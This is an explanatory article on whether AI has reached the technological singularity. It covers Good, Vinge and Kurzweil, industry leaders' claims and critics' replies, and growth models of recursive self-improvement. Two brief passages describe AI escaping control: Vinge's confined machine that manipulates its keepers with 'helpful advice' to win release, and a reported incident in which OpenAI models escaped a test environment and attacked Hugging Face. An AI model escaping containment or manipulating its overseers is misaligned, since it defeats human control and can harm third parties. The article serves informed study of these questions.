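# Has AI reached the technological singularity? The evidence on autonomous recursive self-improvement in 2025 and 2026

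## What the singularity is and who says it has begun

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and drives change too fast for people to predict or control. Most accounts of how it might happen involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. If this process becomes fast enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The idea dates to the 1960s, and for decades mostly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed it. Since June 2025, the heads of several leading AI companies have said that the singularity, or its first stage, has begun. Many researchers disagree, and some of the same companies say that AI does not yet improve itself without people.

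### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician Irving John Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He argued that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

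Part of this follows from the definition, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. The explosion does not follow as easily. Improvements may get harder to find as machines get better, in which case progress speeds up only if each new machine improves on the last by enough to outweigh the extra difficulty. That depends on quantities the argument does not specify. Good reasoned from a machine that surpasses people at everything, but his argument requires only that it surpass them at designing machines, even if it has no skill at poetry or law.

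In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage but shifted the emphasis to the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He credited the word "singularity" to John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of accelerating technology bringing human affairs as we know them to an end. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Such entities might come from computers alone, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge treated self-improvement as a consequence of their creation. He saw no reason why these entities, once they drove progress, would not create still more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale.

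Vinge expected people to lose both foresight and control. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", and he thought an ultraintelligent machine would not remain humankind's tool, although Good had hoped it would. Nor did he think that confining the machine would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find "helpful advice" to offer that would also lead to their release. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and the current claims that it has begun fall within that range. If he was wrong and it never came, he expected computer hardware to stop improving, because people could not automate the design work that each new generation requires.

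In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a period in which technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributed this to a general acceleration of technology, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He estimated that the rate of fundamental innovation was doubling every decade, and the power of information technology about every year. In his account, people take part in the change by merging with their machines, and the resulting world is "still human". In mathematics, a function with a singularity, such as 1/x, grows past every limit as x approaches zero, but Kurzweil expected the growth of technology to stay finite and to look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves. He wrote in 2005 that humanity was already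 in "the early stages of this transition".

| | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | The mechanism of the whole argument | An expected result of superhuman intelligence | One part of a general acceleration, in which people also improve themselves |
| Superhuman intelligence | The starting condition | The defining feature | Comes from the merger of people and machines |
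| Loss of prediction | Applies to the design of later machines | Existing models of the world fail | Apparent to unenhanced people, while growth follows a known curve |
| Loss of control | Avoidable if the machine is docile | Expected | Not part of the definition |

The world can therefore be in Kurzweil's singularity while still far from Vinge's, which requires machines that exceed human intelligence and a future that nobody can model. Kurzweil's version has no threshold, so people could have claimed to be in its early stages in 2005 as easily as they can now.

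### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most frontier models today are large language models, which are networks of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters.

Developers begin by collecting text, computer code and images, filtering out what is useless or harmful, and adding worked examples and practice problems. They also write training code, the software that feeds this data through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its output. Before training a full-sized model, researchers run many small experiments, changing the mixture of data, the design of the network or the rule for adjusting weights, and keep what seems to help. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so choosing which results to trust takes skill.

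The training run comes next and takes most of the computing power that goes into the final model. In the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text. In later stages, the training code rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. Developers then evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They use the results when developing the next model.

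*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The division is useful because AI might take over one long before the other.

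Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), stress that a model does not learn while people use it. Its weights stay fixed once training ends, and making it more intelligent takes another training run, with new data that people have selected, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. With present methods, "self-improvement" therefore means that one model helps to make the next, not that a model grows more intelligent as it runs.

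An agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal by using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. An ordinary program called the scaffold gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold first sends the model the goal and a description of the tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run a test. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to a record of the steps so far, and sends the whole record, including the goal, back to the model for the next step. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit stops it.

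Agents have turned an old speculation into a practical question. According to Anthropic, its staff in 2023 asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their editors. From 2025, agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they ran the code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents.

### Assistance, optimisation and autonomy

Some uses of AI in AI development are much stronger evidence of autonomous self-improvement than others. In AI-assisted research, people direct and judge the work while AI does part of it. For example, an engineer who asks an agent to write a program that cleans up training data, then reads and corrects the result, is doing AI-assisted research, even if the agent wrote all the code.

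Optimisation against a fixed test gives the AI more freedom. People choose a goal and supply an evaluator, meaning the test, program or person that determines whether a proposed change is an improvement, and the AI searches for changes that score well. Anthropic runs a test like this with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. A model can far outdo skilled people at such a task, but people chose speed as the goal and defined what counted as correct.

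In autonomous recursive self-improvement, the AI also sets the goals, judges the results and builds its successor without people, and the successor does the same. Optimisation against a fixed test does not automatically lead to this. An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 came close. Agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment to test them and shared their findings. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the experiment is still optimisation against a test.

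### The claims since June 2025

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". His evidence was more modest. Scientists had told OpenAI that they were two or three times more productive than before AI, and AI could speed up AI research as well. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. He also described loops outside the laboratory, in which profits from AI pay for more data centres and robots may one day build robots. In his account, the singularity "happens bit by bit" and feels manageable to live through, which is closer to Kurzweil's long curve than to Vinge's runaway.

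Mark Zuckerberg made a narrower claim a few weeks later. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He gave no example, so readers cannot tell whether the systems had done more than optimise something against a test Meta's engineers had written.

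Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, has said since January 2026 that the singularity is here, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In March, he said that each xAI model "is built by the one before it" and that people were gradually dropping out of the process, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* He added that the process was still not fully automated, two months after he began announcing the singularity, but that it might be by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027.

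On 22 July 2026, Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in reply to another user's list of recent events. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼马斯克豪言*, a Chinese report on the exchange, reproduces the list: three advances in mathematics, a project that uncovered software flaws, and an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These events are evidence of what AI can do, but none is a case of AI building better AI.

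Altman followed on 25 July, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He contrasted the present with a decade earlier, when he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it. In this remark, he did not repeat his 2025 qualification that the process was still larval.

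Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity at an earlier stage. On 20 May 2026, he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of current agents as a dress rehearsal, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. Not all the industry's leaders like the word. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential", Axios reports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2026 that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, had in effect arrived. But he has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

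### The denials

Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and tried several definitions himself. If the singularity means growth beyond human control, he argued, it has not arrived, because people can still switch the systems off. A person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. If the singularity means that people merge with computers, that has not happened either. To test Good's standard, a machine that surpasses any human expert, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and drafting legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases. By his count in the summer of 2026, AI could do at most two of the ten.

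The off switch is a good argument against the claim that control is already lost. The ten tasks are a weaker test of self-improvement, because they measure whether AI surpasses people at everything. Good's mechanism requires only that an AI be superb at designing AI, even if it writes terrible screenplays.

In the University of Sydney article of 31 July 2026, Riemer and Peter point out that the model learned nothing from breaking into Hugging Face and that its weights did not change. They grant that models help generate training data and improve the scaffolds around them, but only within a cycle that people start. They also reject the comparison with human intelligence, arguing that people and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale. They are right that the weights are frozen, which rules out a program that suddenly starts rewriting itself. But this does not show that improvement from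 one model to the next is impossible or slow. A series of models with frozen weights could still improve at an increasing rate if each one did more of the work of building the next. Their argument depends mainly on the observation that people start and steer the cycle, and that could change.

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, finds nothing new in the loop. He told Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and that in computing it is as old as compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run. Programmers have long used compilers to build better compilers without causing an intelligence explosion, so feedback alone is not enough to cause one. Crowcroft does accept that the point at which AI improves mainly through AI coding and optimising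 itself is "slowly arriving".

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told the same outlet that an exponential curve always looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, wherever one stands on it, so the feeling of having reached a critical moment is no evidence of one. Altman had used almost the same image in 2025 to explain why the singularity would feel gentle. Seth thinks that people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight, and that it would have to be "good at everything and change everything".

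The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that the moment might pass unnoticed, as it would for someone falling into a black hole, but he sees more in the present systems than Seth does. The Week quotes him on the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He thinks current AI still lacks continual learning, so working with it is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

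A denial also came from inside the industry, in the Anthropic essay of 4 June 2026 already described, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. They define recursive self-improvement as a system's ability to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," they wrote, adding that it was not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. They said AI still falls short in judgement, meaning the choice of goals in both engineering and research. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and some readers saw marketing in its forecast of machines that might soon build themselves. The admission that machines do not yet do so is harder to explain as marketing, and Favaro and Clark had access to internal records that outside critics lack.

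### How much of the dispute is about words

Several of these statements conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that some AI companies count any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous work by AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that in a loose sense it has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI's June 2026 statement that there are "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". Anthropic said the same month that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was describing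 the beginnings of a process and Anthropic its completion. By September OpenAI too was describing "full RSI" as something it did not yet know how to reach safely.

News coverage has also defined the terms more loosely. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, but Scientific American rendered this as building successors "with little human input". Axios described the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. AI-assisted research alone might meet that description, though neither Good nor Vinge would have recognised it as the event they meant. Axios did report in the same article that people still choose research goals, check results and run the computing infrastructure.

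Agreeing on a definition would resolve only some of the disagreement, because people also disagree about facts, such as how much AI speeds up its own development and whether people are still needed. "Surpassing human intelligence" is the hardest part of the idea to test because, as Riemer and Peter point out, machines are far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. Recursive self-improvement and its effects leave clearer evidence, and five questions cover them.

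1. **Does AI contribute to its own development?** Thickstun and Crowcroft both accept that it does, so what needs measuring is how much, and in which parts of the work.
2. **Does each gain enlarge the next?** A tool can speed up research once and then leave it at a steady, faster pace. Recursive self-improvement requires that a better model also makes the following improvement easier or faster.
3. **Is that feedback strong enough to last?** Good ideas may become harder to find, and chips, electricity or data may run short. A loop can be real and still fade.
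4. **Does it run without people setting goals and judging results?** If people still supply the evaluator, the process is not autonomous, however much of the labour AI performs.
5. **Has progress escaped prediction or control?** For Vinge's singularity, forecasts of AI progress would have to fail because events outrun them, or people would have to lose the ability to direct and stop the systems they build.

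## When self-improvement compounds and when it fades

Good's argument left open whether each gain in AI would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next. Economists have measured this difficulty in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). A short equation shows when AI would overcome this difficulty.

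### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general, and several recent papers apply it to AI. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when developers can get the same result from half the computing power. Let E stand for research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. The speed at which software improves is then

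dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, for example, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β is greater than 0 and reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

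(dA/dt) / A = δ · E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as efficiency, A, rises, so research effort, E, has to grow to keep the rate steady. Each doubling of E multiplies the numerator by 2^λ, which offsets λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r, and it is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, or E = cA. Putting this into the equation gives

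(dA/dt) / A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, r is 1 and software improves at a steady exponential rate. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the test as whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the number of AI researchers can double again, and the cycle repeats.

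Under this equation, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If β = 1, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the one before at r = 1.3, and about 1.23 times as long at r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 9.7 months at r = 1.3 and about 14.8 months at r = 0.7.

| | r = 1.3 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
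|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. AI does all the research in all three columns, so self-improvement can fade even when no people are involved.

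Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but r = 1.3 then requires a λ of 1.3, above the limit of 1. More realistic values of 0.65 for λ and 0.5 for β also give an r of 1.3, but each doubling then takes about 90% as long as the last. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth speeds up, and their sizes determine how sharply.

In this model, the number of AI researchers grows, but each stays as clever as before. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent.

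### Why growth would stop short of infinity

In the r = 1.3 column, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only 64 months. In the equation, A becomes infinite at that point, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual view is that the equation could describe part of the growth well and then stop applying.

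One reason is that every turn of the loop takes time. Someone or something has to design, train, test and deploy each successor. Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period, and their finite gains add up to a finite total.

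Suppose that each turn doubles efficiency and that no turn can take less than a month. In the r = 1.3 example, the software reaches this limit after 12 doublings, a little under five years in. From then on it doubles every month, or 4,096-fold a year. Ord expects a similar pattern if AI research becomes fully automated. Growth would climb from the pace of human research to a much higher steady rate, and later flatten as the software approached a ceiling.

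An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, whereas training a new model takes months. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly unless the model changes too. Growth might hit a ceiling set by the chips, the design of neural networks or the available training data, and that ceiling could be far below the greatest possible intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect friction to slow such growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows where the curve would flatten. A ceiling two doublings away would prevent an explosion, but one twenty doublings away would allow a millionfold gain.

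### A faster laboratory and a compounding one

If AI cuts a laboratory's doubling time from 12 months to six and it stays there, the laboratory has had a one-off speed-up. In a compounding process with r = 1.3, the next doublings would take 4.9 and then 4.0 months. Ord warns that a large one-off speed-up could still be dangerous, since a tenfold one would produce a decade of progress every year. But without further gains, the curve would keep the same shape and there would be no explosion.

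Self-improvement that compounds is hard to tell apart at the start from self-improvement that fades. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, as quoted in Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron*. Either process could produce that increase.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why speed-ups often level off. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A job that took 100 days now takes 28, with 8 days for the accelerated part and 20 for the rest. The whole job is about 3.6 times faster, and the unchanged work takes up more than two thirds of the time. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the job would still take 20 days, so it can never become more than five times faster.

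Anthropic cites Amdahl's law in its essay on AI that builds itself and says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. It also argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because people could spend their time on the small share of work that sets direction while Claude does the rest. Amdahl's law does not support that conclusion. If people keep 5% of the work and do it no faster than before, AI can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of twenty, an enormous but one-time gain. The gains can keep compounding only if the part that people do keeps shrinking or speeding up.

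The ceiling is less rigid in practice than in the formula, because the formula assumes a fixed mix of work. If experiments come to need almost no staff time, a laboratory can run a hundred rough ones instead of carefully planning one. That replaces some scarce human judgement with machine labour, though it also uses more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the software itself. Suppose the computing needed for training is the sum of what two procedures use, and AI can improve only one of them. The total falls quickly at first, but soon nearly all the remaining computing goes to the procedure that AI cannot improve. A single component can also hit its own limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially where a program can check with little computing whether a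 change works.

### Does research need more chips or only more labour?

So far, this section has counted only labour as research effort, but AI research also needs computing power. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI supplied a million new researchers, it is unclear whether they could make up for the shortage of chips or would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

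Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can readily replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. If labour and computing power are substitutes, an intelligence explosion could happen on existing hardware, because abundant AI researchers could design smaller experiments and learn more from each. If they are strong complements, extra researchers would achieve very little until more chips arrived.

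Even a mild dependence on chips raises the value of r needed for self-improvement to compound. Suppose doubling labour alone raises total effort by only 26%, as it would if labour accounted for a third of effort in the usual economic sense. AI that doubled its own labour on a fixed stock of chips would then compound its gains only if r exceeded 3.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to try to measure whether AI laboratories can substitute one for the other. If they can, they should shift strongly towards whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. If researchers can learn little about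 a large model by testing a technique on a small one, useful experiments become more expensive every year.

Computing power could also be a bottleneck because better algorithms may pay off only at larger scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past improvements in algorithms had helped large training runs more than small ones. If that pattern holds, even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for bigger computers before its ideas made much difference. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but offer another explanation, which is that laboratories were scaling up throughout this period and so had more reason to look for algorithms that work at large scale than for others. Researchers limited to fixed hardware might find different algorithms.

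Anthropic expects that if AI takes over its own development, available computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods will determine how fast that development proceeds. A chip shortage could therefore limit the speed of self-improvement even if people were no longer involved.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past data. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both of which can in principle be measured. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software probably improved faster than the research workforce grew, which would put r above 1.

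*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were very wide and included values above and below 1.

These estimates compare progress with the number of researchers alone, but the number of chips grew over the same period. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on the additional chips. If so, AI labour on a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the estimates suggest. More data of the same kind will not fix this problem.

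Cunningham and colleagues count both inputs. They use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year. Research staff and experimental computing have each grown at roughly the same rate, which gives an r of about 1. With the same inputs, other published estimates of software progress would put r on either side of the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training at frontier scale, which would make r about 0.8. Anson Ho's 2026 estimate, which covers all of model development, is ten times a year and would make r about 2.1.

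### The 2026 calibration

An r of 1 is enough only if AI does all the research and research effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption. In their version, acceleration sustains itself without growth in staff or chips if

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort to keep the loop going, or increase it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

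The estimate of how much a point has been worth in practice starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, and the self-improvement loop fades.

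This calculation probably overstates the strength of the loop for two reasons. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it rests on people's own estimates. The figure also describes the tasks people do, whereas research effort includes experiments that an assistant does not necessarily make cheaper.

The calculation could also err in the other direction. The 9% is an average, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, well above the threshold. The result is equally sensitive to r. With Ho's tenfold estimate of yearly software progress, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r again.

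Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for chips and data that make the next model better. This is close to the loop outside the laboratory that Altman described in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues include it in their theory but leave it out of their calculation, partly because it works more slowly. Self-improvement that would fade through software alone might continue with the added chips and data.

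A self-sustaining loop could also be narrow. AI might improve quickly at tasks that speed up its own training, such as making code run faster, but slowly at work whose quality is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

In a research note, METR (2026), where Cunningham and Whitfill work, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. METR is least certain about how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models improve, and it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence against a self-sustaining loop in mid-2026, and it gives little indication of how close one might be.

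### The criticality model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the problem as a matter of stability. If a laboratory makes one small extra improvement, does its effect grow or shrink over the following generations? Epidemiologists ask the same about infections, and Burtsev borrows their idea of a reproduction number:

reproduction number = closure × gain ÷ hardening

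Whether self-improvement compounds depends on gain multiplied by closure and divided by hardening. Gain is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Closure is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next model. Hardening is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. If the result is above 1, small improvements amplify from one generation to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. With a gain of 3, a closure of 0.5 and a hardening of 2, the result is 0.75. If the laboratory became better at using what its AI produced, so that closure rose to 0.8, the result would be 1.2, although the AI was no more capable.

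The growth model is the special case in which closure is complete and capability rises by one fixed step each time efficiency doubles. Gain then corresponds to λ and hardening to β, so the reproduction number equals r.

Burtsev's model also includes a delay between an improvement and the faster research that results from it. The delay does not affect whether gains amplify, but it limits how fast they can. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small extra gain takes at least about ten months to double, however much staff and computing power the laboratory adds.

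The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to whether self-improvement is compounding. A laboratory with vast resources can advance quickly with a reproduction number below 1, while one whose number has just risen above 1 may look no different from before. Feedback that fades can still bring superintelligence sooner. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet feedback shortens the wait from 96 years to 74. In another, the number rises only slightly above 1 for a while, and the wait falls to about 25 years.

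Several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none would alone. If two equal laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Estimates for a single company would not include this effect.

These scenarios are illustrations. Burtsev chose the gain, the hardening and the path of closure to produce different outcomes, and says that direct evidence does not yet establish any of the three. He set the pace of progress without feedback so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050, in line with earlier expert surveys. The model's dates therefore have no value as forecasts.

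### Naam's estimate and the case against it

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more doubtful than Cunningham and colleagues. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If he means the same kind of strength as in the calibration above, where the three terms must multiply to more than 1, his estimate implies a product of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with about 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Both fall short, but a modest improvement in how much AI helps researchers could close the gap from 0.6, while closing Naam's would take a much larger change.

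His main argument is that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, and that taking people out of the process does not remove those diminishing returns. The r = 0.7 column of the growth model supports him on autonomy. But an explosion is still possible if research effort grows fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, which are present in every column (β is above 0), including the one that accelerates. The same reply applies to the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. Their model, as Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out.

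Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that sheer numbers of AI agents mostly could not make up the difference. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but does little to help them solve harder ones. In the growth model, that would mean a low λ. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argues that the more agents and computing power a laboratory adds, the more work it loses or repeats. Both arguments depend on how well today's agents divide up a problem, and Naam says his conclusion should change if the data do.

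The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, Smith reports. Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition in 2023 to solving famous problems in 2026, and expects their persistence to produce many easy gains in AI as well. The comparison is strongest for tasks with a quick automatic check. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but the only way to be sure that an idea improves a large model may be to train one, in which case progress depends on chips as well as persistence.

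Smith, who published Naam's essays on his blog, is undecided and notes that Naam's case rests on many assumptions. Naam agrees that the field needs better data and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers have much better figures for the resources going into AI and the models coming out than for the process that connects them, which is where self-improvement would happen.

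| Quantity | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | Estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on scale and on how much of development they cover |
| Growth of research staff | About 2 to 3 times a year at leading companies, from headcounts that include other staff |
| Effect of software efficiency on capability | About 4.5 index points per doubling, inferred from the effect of computing power |
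| Effect of capability on research effort | Almost no direct evidence, only surveys and indirect measures |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers | No public data |
| Whether labour can replace computing power | One attempt, with inconclusive results |
| Gain, closure and hardening | No direct estimates |

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment to fill part of the gap, in which a company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

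Even a good measurement would apply only to the conditions under which it was made. Ord shows that a loop can meet the condition for acceleration over one range of capability and fail to meet it over the next, so researchers would have to keep repeating the measurement as models improved.

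## Systems that improve code and algorithms against a fixed test

Some AI systems already improve parts of the process that produces AI, and people often cite them as examples of self-improvement. They all change code, score the results on a fixed test, and use the best versions as the starting point for further changes. They differ in what the model may change and in whether a successful change makes the model better at finding the next one.

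### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent of that name that searches for better algorithms. A person gives it a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs on that problem. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs it has tried. In each round, it shows some of the better ones to two of Google's Gemini models, which suggest changes. Gemini Flash quickly produces many ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro adds depth. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the new programs. Only top-ranked programs that work correctly enter the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), and the ranking preserves some variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

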